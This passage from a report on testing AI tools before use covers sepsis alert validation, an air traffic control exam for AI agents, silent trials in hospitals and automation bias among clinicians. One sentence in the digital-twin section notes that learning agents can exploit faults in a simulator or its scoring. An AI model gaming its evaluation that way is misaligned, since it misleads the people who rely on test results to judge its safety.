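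The second version was already sending alerts during this study, so an alert could have prompted the culture and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the second version, which makes a large distortion less likely. However, the first version had been sending alerts before the switch, so the earlier rates were subject to the same influence.

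The method of counting can change the results even more. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the second version ran silently, without local adjustment. They first used a common method, which takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But this method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, and a nurse cannot know in advance which eight hours will matter. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left the model little time to raise a false alarm about them.

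The researchers then checked, hour by hour through each stay, whether a high recent score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted the alert for eight hours after it went off, as hospitals often do to spare staff repeated alerts, the AUC fell to 0.53.

These last figures come from a preprint and one hospital group. Wong, Currey and colleagues also judged individual scores, over a twelve-hour window, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The local adjustment may explain part of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues' method may explain another part, because they averaged separate results for each hour since admission, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains by scoring new arrivals higher for their greater risk. The two studies' workload results are closer. Even in the more favourable study, staff would have to evaluate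 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within twelve hours.

Independent tests have covered few of the hospitals that use such tools. A review reported by TechTarget found 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025, at 34 sites. By then, according to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

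### Simulating a care pathway

Past records show what happened after the doctors' decisions, but not what would have happened if somebody had acted on the AI tool's alert. Researchers can estimate that by simulating the whole care pathway, from the patient's arrival to treatment and discharge.

For the sepsis alert, programmers would create a virtual hospital where patients arrive at a realistic rate and some develop sepsis. The virtual alert catches a set share of these cases and raises a set number of false alarms. A nurse responds right away or, if busy, later, and ignores some alerts. A doctor then orders antibiotics. After simulating thousands of nights, the programmers compare the time to treatment with and without the alert, then rerun the simulation with one fewer nurse or a different alert threshold. They might find that a more sensitive alert delays treatment because the nurses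 are busy with false alarms.

Few developers run such simulations. Lam (2026), in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found them in only 21 of the 886 studies of decision-support tools that the search identified. Nineteen of the 21 measured outcomes for patients, ten measured processes such as waiting times, and six measured costs. None measured the effect on clinicians' well-being, although five simulated clinicians' behaviour or capacity, such as how often they follow an alert. Eight studies used the simulation to improve the tool as well as to test it. One of these chose a sepsis model's threshold by weighing false alarms against missed cases.

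Lam's search dates from May 2023 and excluded proprietary tools whose makers had not disclosed how they work, so companies may run more simulations than Lam counted. Lam also did not assess the quality of the 21 studies, which matters because a simulation's result depends on its assumptions. If the programmers assume that nurses act on 80 per cent of alerts and the true figure is 30 per cent, the virtual hospital will treat patients sooner than the real one. Simulation is probably most useful for ruling tools out. An alert that barely helps when the virtual nurses are always free and always obey it is unlikely to be worth piloting.

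### An air traffic control exam for machines

Evaluators need a simulator for air traffic control, even when testing the tool alone, because an instruction to climb changes where an aircraft goes and therefore which decisions come next. They can test a sepsis tool on old records because its scores do not change those records.

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers built a digital twin of the airspace that London's area controllers manage. A digital twin is a detailed virtual copy that draws on data from the real system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which uses records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and a live feed. A user picks one or more of the 32 sectors for an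 AI agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks. When one enters a chosen sector, the simulator takes over and the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions.

Real aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently depending on their weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot. The twin combines a physical model with random variation learned from past flights, so an agent cannot rely on every aircraft behaving the same way. In a test on one week of traffic in 2019, the twin's single best predictions of descent rates were off by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model.

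The researchers also wanted an accepted standard for judging the agents, so they adapted one from the college where NATS trains its controllers. New trainees there take a five-month basic course, based on legal requirements, with classroom study and about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues turned this course into Machine Basic Training, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). The college grades trainees on six competencies. The machine version assesses safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It leaves out communication and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes.

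Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. Each agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considers the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A single small error will probably not fail an agent, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

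The researchers tested two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon, in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the best set of routes and heights by repeatedly adjusting its plans. The developers then revised Hawk and retested it on the exam in August.

| Competency | What the agent has to do | Falcon, January | Hawk, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
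| Safety | Keep aircraft apart, and make sure they would stay apart without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Use turns, climbs and descents effectively | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Hand aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

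The assessor's written comments explain the change. In January, Hawk missed agreed exit heights three times in two of the runs, and its plans were often short-term. Its developers changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, which is true of the number of competencies, but the missing one is safety. The safety reports also show the value of expert assessors. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Neither agent's safety report recorded a breach, so a simple count of failures would have shown no problem. By the rule of three, however, 90 minutes without a breach only puts an upper limit of about two an hour on the rate. In the same 90 minutes, the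 instructors noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six occasions when it had not ensured separation, meaning that the aircraft stayed apart but might not have done so if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed.

Some of Hawk's improvement between the rounds may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same three in August, its developers had already read detailed reports on its mistakes in them. New exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

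### Whether the exam measures the same ability

Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors could grade agents as consistently as human trainees. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a standard scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The researchers call this strong, and agreement was no weaker for the agents. Instructors could still grade the same run differently, which is a good reason for a separate assessor to review the reports.

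Consistent grades do not show that the exam measures the same ability in Hawk as in a human trainee. The college judges a trainee on more than three half-hour runs. She has also studied weather, aircraft performance and aviation law, and taken written and oral exams. Her instructors have watched her learn for months, and they know from experience what a person who controls traffic well can usually do in other situations. They have no such experience with Hawk. An agent might handle every crossing conflict in the exam correctly and then do something senseless in a situation its rules do not cover. Proposals to license AI tools the way authorities license professionals face the same difficulty.

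The machine version also requires less than the full course for human trainees. Agents send instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots. The simulator updates the flight records that trainees must keep themselves, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors are already in place, so a "satisfactory" in coordination covers only part of what a trainee must show. Trainees must pass the full course before they can even begin advanced training.

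The grades may also favour agents that work like people. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's better scores for controlling partly to its being based on expert advice, which made its techniques easier to recognise. Falcon's highly optimised routes were further from what the college teaches, so some of its lower marks could reflect an unfamiliar style instead of worse control. Style still matters for safety if people will work beside the agent, because a controller who cannot anticipate its next move will find it harder to notice a mistake.

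Despite these limits, the exam is a demanding way to find weaknesses. A failure is more informative than a pass would be, because if an agent cannot keep aircraft safely apart in a simplified sector with no radio to manage, there is little reason to expect it to do so over London.

### What simulator fidelity leaves out

For the exam, the researchers needed the virtual Medway to behave like the college's simulator. They replayed the instructions from 46 trainee runs and compared the aircraft's paths in the two simulators. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. At least 92 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits in each of the three exercises, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This is good evidence that the agents faced the intended problems, but it doesn't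 show that either simulator matches real air traffic. The evidence about London flights concerns a different part of the twin, because the exam used a separate model of aircraft movement tuned to the college's simulator.

Pepper and colleagues list several limits of the London twin. It simplifies the busy lower airspace around the airports and does not yet learn from live radar how a particular aircraft is performing. People also have to set up emergencies such as radio failures, cabin decompressions and intruding aircraft by hand, so an agent will meet only those they thought to include.

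The twin can run a single sector at about 50 times real time, which would give an agent 1,200 hours of practice in a day, but a clean record over those hours would still apply only to the traffic the simulator generates. Learning agents can also exploit faults in a simulator or its scoring, and more practice gives them more chances to find one.

The researchers tested the simulated flights against real ones directed by human controllers. An agent that gives sequences of instructions unlike a human controller's may put aircraft into situations for which nobody has compared the simulator with reality. Pepper and colleagues have so far made a case only for the twin's accuracy, and they consider it unclear whether regulators should assess a twin and its agents separately or together.

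## Silent trials on live data

A silent trial uses real patients and data from the hospital's own systems, so it doesn't depend on how realistic a simulator is. Running the sepsis alert unseen on the wards takes more work than testing it on past records, mostly because engineers have to connect it to the hospital's systems and reviewers have to find out afterwards who was ill.

### Freezing, connecting and hiding the tool

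The hospital first has to freeze the model and the code that cleans the data, converts units and fills gaps, because a change to any of these can change a score. Freezing them also prevents a form of leakage in which researchers tune the model to the data used to test it. In the silent trial described in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer*, the researchers ran their model on slides that did not exist when they finalised it.

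Engineers then connect the alert to live data. In an old record, the result of a 2 pm blood sample can look as if it was available at 2 pm. On the ward, the laboratory may not release it until 3.10 pm, and a nurse may type in the 2 pm pulse at the end of her shift. According to *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), tests on past records are not enough, partly because some data that seem available in those records are missing when the model runs.

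The log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct each prediction later. PACS-AI, a platform for running AI on medical images, records the inputs, output, time, model version and any clinician interaction for every prediction, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). The sepsis log should also record each time the alert failed to produce a score.

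Hiding the output requires care if the researchers also treat patients, because a doctor who has read the alerts cannot forget them on her ward round. The risk that the scores will influence treatment is greater when they are stored in the hospital's record system. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes this arrangement at a heart clinic in Amsterdam, where researchers can open the scores but nobody uses them to guide care.

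### Finding out who was ill

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the wards during the trial and 20 develop sepsis. The alert flags 16 of the 20, along with 98 patients who never develop it. The hospital does not yet know which patients developed sepsis. It could infer this from antibiotic orders and cultures, as in a test on past records, but it would then overlook the patients whose sepsis the doctors missed.

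A better method is to have senior doctors who have not seen the alerts read patients' notes, for example those of all 114 flagged patients and a random 200 of the other 886. Only four of those 886 had sepsis, so a sample of 200 would contain about one of them on average. There is a 36 per cent chance that it would contain none, which would make it look as if the alert had missed nobody. A hospital that wants a reliable estimate of missed cases therefore has to review far more unflagged patients than flagged ones.

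The reviewers also need to establish when each illness began. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes that independent assessors identify the period in which each patient must have become ill. An alert counts as an early warning if it comes after that period but before staff recognised the illness. If doctors were already treating six of the 16 flagged patients when the alerts went off, the alerts could have helped at most ten.

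Usual care continues during a silent trial and can change the outcome being predicted. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a non-medical example, in which a model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless. Over the next year, while officials allocated help in their usual way, 22 of them used homelessness services. But 12 people on the list had received rental assistance, and some of them may have kept their homes because of it. The model may have been right that those people were at risk, but they would count as false alarms.

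The outcome also determines how long the trial must last. Sepsis develops within days, so three months is long enough. The Amsterdam model predicts hospital admission or death within two years, so nobody can fully score its first predictions until two years have passed.

Evaluators then break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity and ward. With 20 cases, this can leave groups of about five, in which one missed patient changes the sensitivity by 20 percentage points. The hospital can run the trial for longer or say that it does not know how well the alert works for a small group, rather than report only the overall sensitivity, which would hide the problem.

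Evaluators should report delays and missing data separately. Suppose the alert produced no score for 30 patients because a laboratory feed was down, and two of them had sepsis. Dropping all 30 from the analysis would overstate how well the alert performed on the ward. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system whenever its required inputs are unavailable, and a silent trial shows how often that would happen.

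### Choosing the alert threshold

The alert produces a risk score, and the hospital must decide how high the score must be to send a nurse a message. Suppose it compares two settings for the same 1,000 patients. Setting A has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning it correctly leaves 90 per cent of patients without sepsis unflagged. Setting B has a higher threshold, with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent.

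| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who are flagged | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Patients without sepsis who are flagged | 98 of 980 | About 29 of 980 |
| Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 14% | 29% |

Setting A finds four more patients at the cost of about 69 more false alerts, or 17 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the hospital weighs a missed case against a false alert. Net benefit puts this judgement into a formula, given in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*:

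net benefit = true alerts/n − (false alerts/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold probability, the risk at which acting and not acting seem equally good. Someone who considers a missed case as bad as nine false alerts should act once the risk exceeds 10 per cent, so p is 0.1 and p/(1 − p) is one ninth. Each false alert therefore cancels one ninth of a true alert.

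Setting A: 16/1,000 − (98/1,000) × 1/9 ≈ 0.0051

Setting B: 12/1,000 − (29.4/1,000) × 1/9 ≈ 0.0087

B is better than A because it is worth as much as finding 8.7 patients with sepsis per 1,000 without any false alerts, compared with 5.1 for A. Sending no alerts would score zero, and flagging everyone would score well below zero.

The ranking reverses if the hospital values a missed case at more than about 17 false alerts. Doctors will disagree about the right number, so it makes sense to calculate the net benefit for several. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests treating the threshold probability as a preference and recommending a model that has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. If the ward's doctors give values between five and 15 false alerts, B is the better choice for all of them. If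 their values range from ten to 30, the calculation cannot settle which model to use.

Net benefit gives every false alert the same weight, though one probably does more harm when a nurse has already answered eleven that night. Hospitals therefore also need to know how many alerts to expect. *P-WIN deployment* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. At its main threshold, the model produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, or about four a day in a full 20-bed unit, and only about one alert in 25 was correct. To compare it fairly with the unit's existing warning tool, the researchers also set the model's threshold so that both produced the same number of alerts. Otherwise, the model might have looked better merely because it produced more alerts. At the matched threshold, the model detected 61 per cent of deteriorations and the existing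 tool detected 39 per cent.

Muting repeated alerts is also part of the setting. It made the second Epic sepsis model's results much worse in the Boston hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm earlier in their stay, and muting the alert after that can silence the correct one.

If the hospital picks the threshold that did best in the trial, the trial results will slightly overstate how well it works, because part of its advantage was luck. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the threshold on the first six weeks of data and testing it on the rest.

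### The decision at the gate

When the silent trial ends, the hospital can do more than deploy the model or abandon it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, list recalibrating the model, changing the threshold or the group of patients, testing further, and postponing its use. Recalibration means adjusting the scores so that, of the patients given a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still need recalibration. If nurses act at a stated risk of 10 per cent when the true risk is 3 per cent, net benefit falls.

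The criteria can also conflict. The hypothetical gate described earlier required the alert to flag at least 75 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Setting B fails that test, although it has the higher net benefit when one missed case counts as much as nine false alerts. A minimum sensitivity implies a judgement about how many false alerts are acceptable to catch one more case, and the hospital should check before the trial that this matches its stated judgement.

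A tool can return to a silent trial later. On PACS-AI, a model that breaches the platform's limits goes back for a new silent check, and the operators restore an earlier version if the problem remains.

### What published trials have measured

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) searched for trials published from 2015 to 2025. They identified 891 articles and included 75. Campanella and colleagues note that these 75 came from 16 countries. Terms, descriptions and reasons for running the trials varied widely.

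The vast majority of the reviewed studies reported technical measures such as the AUC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The reviewers also found relatively little about how people would interact with the tool or whether patients and staff had a say in it.

The most serious of these gaps is in checking a tool's answers against patients' true condition. A trial that takes its outcomes from the hospital's routine codes can confirm that the data feed works, but any mistakes in the codes carry over into its results. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a stricter trial. Researchers silently ran the system on 884 clinical notes to look for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, and compared its answers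 with human review. The system agreed with the reviewers on the severity of the side effects in 62 per cent of notes, and performed worse overall than it had on past records.

Free text takes more work to check because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a crucial fact. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that reviewers score drafts for errors, omissions and unsupported statements before any clinician sees them.

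Published trials probably give too favourable a picture, because hospitals have little reason to write up a model they dropped. Melissa McCradden, who has worked on silent trials at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. The kidney model's trial is unusually valuable because its developers reported a complete failure.

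### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Kwong and colleagues tested a model meant to predict from an ultrasound image whether a child's swollen kidney would need surgery, which could spare some infants invasive tests. On held-back images from the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 69 per cent. In the first silent trial, which covered 523 kidney scans from 150 patients between August and December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified every scan as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100 per cent and its specificity was zero.

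The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. The balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or the right raised the AUC only to 0.51.

The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84, without any information about age or side. JPEG compression alters fine detail that people barely notice but a model can come to depend on. Further tests on the original JPEGs could not have revealed the problem.

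After retraining the model on both sets of images, the researchers ran the second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The image-only version's AUC recovered to 0.92, but its specificity was 52 per cent, lower than in the original test, and only about one flagged scan in five showed a kidney that needed surgery. The researchers had set the threshold to give a sensitivity of 90 per cent, but it gave 99 per cent, so a higher threshold would probably have removed many false alarms while still meeting their target.

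Kwong and colleagues found that sensitivity was above 90 per cent in every subgroup for which they could calculate it. For girls it was 100 per cent, but that result rests on only six obstructed kidneys. The model could miss as many as 39 per cent of such kidneys and still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all six. Surgery is also an imperfect outcome measure, as they acknowledge, because whether a child has it depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

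### A smaller drop at Great Ormond Street

In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicts whether a heart patient will stay longer than three days, which helps staff plan beds. It ran silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

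Accuracy fell from 0.88 in the earlier test to 0.776 (0.766 in the paper's discussion), so the share of wrong predictions rose from 12 per cent to about 22 per cent. Rigny and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as consistent with the earlier test. Sensitivity fell by about nine points for both short and long stays, so a change in the mix of stays can explain little of the drop in accuracy.

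One possible cause is the timing of the predictions. The researchers trained the model on everything recorded during the first day and assumed that the diagnosis codes were available by then. In the silent trial, the model made its predictions on admission, when some of that information may not have existed yet.

A model that is right about three times in four may still help with bed planning, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. But the decision on whether a ten-point drop is acceptable belongs at the gate, and a minimum accuracy set in advance would have settled it without debate over the word "consistent".

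### Software for running silent trials

Every hospital that runs a silent trial has to find eligible patients, fetch their data, run the model and deal with crashes. Engineers often write new programs for each trial. Campanella and colleagues built STEP, the Silent Trial Engine for Pathology, so that laboratories can reuse most of this work.

At regular intervals, STEP searches a laboratory's records for new cases and sends each suitable slide to the frozen model. It identifies each job by the slide and the model version, so overlapping searches don't process a slide twice, and results from different versions stay separate. STEP records failed jobs, and staff can rerun them. Staff can also attach information that arrives later, such as the true answer from a slower laboratory test.

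Three institutions in New York and Munich have used STEP to test EAGLE, a model that looks for signs of a mutation in the EGFR gene on ordinary slides of lung tumours. Knowing whether a tumour has the mutation helps doctors choose a drug. Campanella and colleagues report no accuracy figures from these trials and say the deployments mainly show that STEP works in different laboratories. They have not yet measured how much effort STEP saves, since each institution still has to build and check its own data connections.

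STEP may be most useful for counting failures outside the model. An evaluator can see how many eligible patients the system found, how many jobs failed and how many results arrived too late to be useful, none of which the AUC measures.

Reusable software also makes it easier to repeat a trial in each new hospital, and EAGLE appears to need such repeat trials. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.89 on a public dataset but 0.83 among 1,759 patients at a US cancer centre, and links differences in performance to patients' ancestry.

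### Consent and hidden warnings

Hospitals often run silent trials without asking each patient for consent, because the trials do not change anyone's treatment. At Great Ormond Street, the ethics approval did not require individual consent because the researchers used routinely collected, anonymised data that never left the hospital. There is also a scientific reason to include everyone, because if the patients who refuse differ from those who agree, the results will not apply to the whole ward.

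That argument concerns consent, but hospitals can still tell patients about the trial and ask what they think of the tool. Kwong and colleagues gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits. Of the 44 who responded, 68 per cent supported the use of AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace their contact with the doctor. The researchers used the answers to decide what to explain to families. The survey was small and the questionnaire had not been validated, but it took little effort and reached families before the tool affected anyone.

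The model in the P-WIN trial flagged eight of the ten cardiac arrests that occurred, but nobody on the ward saw those alerts. However, about 24 of every 25 alerts were wrong, and before the trial nobody knew how far to trust them. Acting on them would also have changed the outcomes that the researchers wanted to measure. A hospital should still decide before a silent trial starts who will look at the results while it runs, and how strong they must be before it stops the trial early. For the sepsis alert, that person should not be treating patients on the wards.

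### What silence cannot show

A silent trial cannot show whether operators notice the output, believe it or act on it. The sepsis alert flags 16 patients with sepsis under setting A and 12 under setting B, so A finds more cases. But suppose nurses act on 60 per cent of alerts under A, because most are false, and on 90 per cent under B. They would then respond to about ten of the patients with sepsis under A and about eleven under B. The silent trial measures how many patients each setting flags, but tests with operators are needed to measure how often nurses act on the alerts.

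A silent trial also cannot show whether visible alerts cause harm, or whether people do better once staff act on the output. The team that built the homelessness model planned a randomised trial for that reason.

### The case for broader trials

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, or CANAIRI, wants silent trials to cover more than accuracy. McCradden and colleagues, who introduced the group in 2025, argue that hospitals could also use the trials to check local fairness, involve patients and test how a tool fits into their work. The group prefers the name "translational trial" and would expand the trials to cover human factors, law, ethics, costs and environmental effects. It plans to agree on common guidance through an international consensus process, and is working with an Aboriginal health unit in Adelaide so that the communities most affected have a say.

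Much of this can be done while the output stays hidden. Nurses can say where on the screen a message should appear, and staff can time how long the tool takes to use. Kwong and colleagues found that people without training could get a prediction in under a minute. But a hospital that had to study costs, law and environmental effects for every tool might run fewer trials, so the guidance will need to distinguish essential studies from desirable ones.

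The support for silent trials comes largely from one network of researchers, CANAIRI. McCradden and three other members helped write the kidney study, another helped write the report by Poursoltan and colleagues, and Tikhomirov is also a member. Their case is still persuasive, because the file-format failure would have been far worse on a ward where doctors could see the predictions. But they rely more on examples like that one than on comparisons between tools that had a silent trial and tools that did not.

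In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden says she would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. Guidance on what the trials must include should come first. If a regulator required silent trials without it, a hospital could comply by running a model for three months and reporting an AUC based on routine codes.

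## Experiments with expert operators outside live service

The training-room experiment with the sepsis alert shows how nurses and doctors respond to the alert's messages, which a silent trial cannot show. No patient's treatment depends on their answers, so the researchers can deliberately give them wrong advice, which would be indefensible on a ward.

Other fields use simulators or run the experiment alongside the live service. Project Bluebird's instructors graded agents that controlled air traffic by themselves, but the same exercises could be used to test whether a human controller does better with an agent's advice. Weather forecasters can try experimental guidance on today's weather while their colleagues issue the official forecast.

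### How researchers set up the experiments

In a reader study, several experts judge the same cases with and without AI. The name comes from radiology, where doctors "read" scans. If everyone starts without AI, they may do better in the second round because they have practised or remember the cases. Researchers can reduce this problem by having half the readers start with AI and by leaving several weeks between rounds. In another design, each expert answers, sees the AI's answer and can then revise their own. This shows what the advice changed, but committing to an answer first may make people more careful than they would be at work.

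Written-case trials use descriptions of patients, and researchers usually assign the tool at random. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model GPT-4 this way. Doctors who had GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients aloud, rather than reading written cases that provide facts a doctor would normally have to ask for. A language model played each patient and answered only what the doctor asked. In 260 consultations, a computer decided at random whether the doctor could see an AI assistant's suggestions. The doctor's list of up to three diagnoses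 included the correct one about 75 per cent of the time with the assistant, compared with 62 per cent without it. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so the assistant may have seemed more useful than it would in an ordinary surgery. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Real errors are often too rare to study, so researchers insert deliberate ones. A hospital could send its nurses wrong-patient messages to estimate the share they catch, then use that rate to estimate how many they would miss. If 20 nurses each received three such messages and together caught 36 of the 60, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60 per cent, with a plausible range of about 47 to 71 per cent. The range would be wider if some nurses checked every message and others checked none.

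### What they measure

Time is the easiest outcome to measure, though accuracy is the more obvious one. In the Spanish study, consultations took an average of 35 seconds longer with the assistant, which would add about 18 minutes over thirty patients. The doctors still rated its usefulness 4.4 out of 5.

Researchers measure workload by asking operators how hard they had to work, or by giving them a small second task and measuring how much their performance on it drops. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Researchers can test it by freezing a simulator, blanking the screen and asking an air traffic controller where each aircraft is and which ones will come into conflict. A tool can improve accuracy while reducing this awareness, and the loss matters most when the tool fails and the controller has to take over.

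Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Operators with automation bias trust the tool too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people using older automated systems overlooked problems that the system did not flag and acted on incorrect advice. Operators can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

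People and machines can make the same mistake independently, so agreement with a wrong answer is not always automation bias. Cusacovich and colleagues could check for shared mistakes of this kind because the assistant also produced suggestions when the doctors could not see them. The table shows how often a doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Visible to the doctor | Hidden from the doctor |
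|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Judging by the comparison with hidden suggestions, automation bias explains about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 29 shared errors to automation bias. Showing the suggestions raised agreement by about the same amount whether they were right or wrong. If that pattern is real, the doctors were swayed by the assistant without being able to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

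### The team arithmetic

Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Its operators catch 40 per cent of those errors but wrongly override 5 per cent of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors, and the operators miss 60 of them. They also wrongly override 45 of the 900 correct answers. The team therefore errs in 105 cases, or 10.5 per cent, slightly more than the AI alone.

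If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that operators catch, and w the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override, then:

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The team does better than the AI alone only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. In this example, the operators would have to catch more than 45 per cent of the errors. In the next table, the operators behave the same way but the AI is different.

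| AI's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

Operators who improve a mediocre tool can make an excellent one worse. In the last row, even if the team caught all 20 errors, it would still add 49 of its own. In practice, operators would probably also behave differently with a better tool, because people who trust a tool more are likely to override and check it less.

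Sometimes the team should be compared with people working without the AI, rather than with the AI alone. If nurses without the alert err in 20 per cent of cases, a team that errs in 10.5 per cent is a big improvement, and no hospital would let the alert prescribe antibiotics by itself. The formula also counts all errors equally. Changing 45 correct answers to wrong ones may be worthwhile if each change leads to an unnecessary blood test and the 40 caught errors could have killed someone.

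Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of about a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the more recent Spanish study, doctors with the assistant were not significantly more or less accurate than the assistant alone.

The overall share of AI errors that people catch can hide large differences between types of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms caused by large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those caused by harmless masses. A hospital that planted only easy errors in its tests would overestimate how well its staff catch errors.

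Whether an operator should override the tool also depends on the operator's experience. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, found that the AI was right in 55 per cent of its disagreements with consultants and 67 per cent of those with junior residents. Agreement among several experts is a stronger reason to reject the AI's answer, but an operator working alone, such as a nurse on a night shift, can't consult a group. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them.

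### Experts given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Because the suggestions did not come from a real AI and the researchers had deliberately won the radiologists' trust, the experiment shows how strong automation bias can be but does not measure its usual strength.

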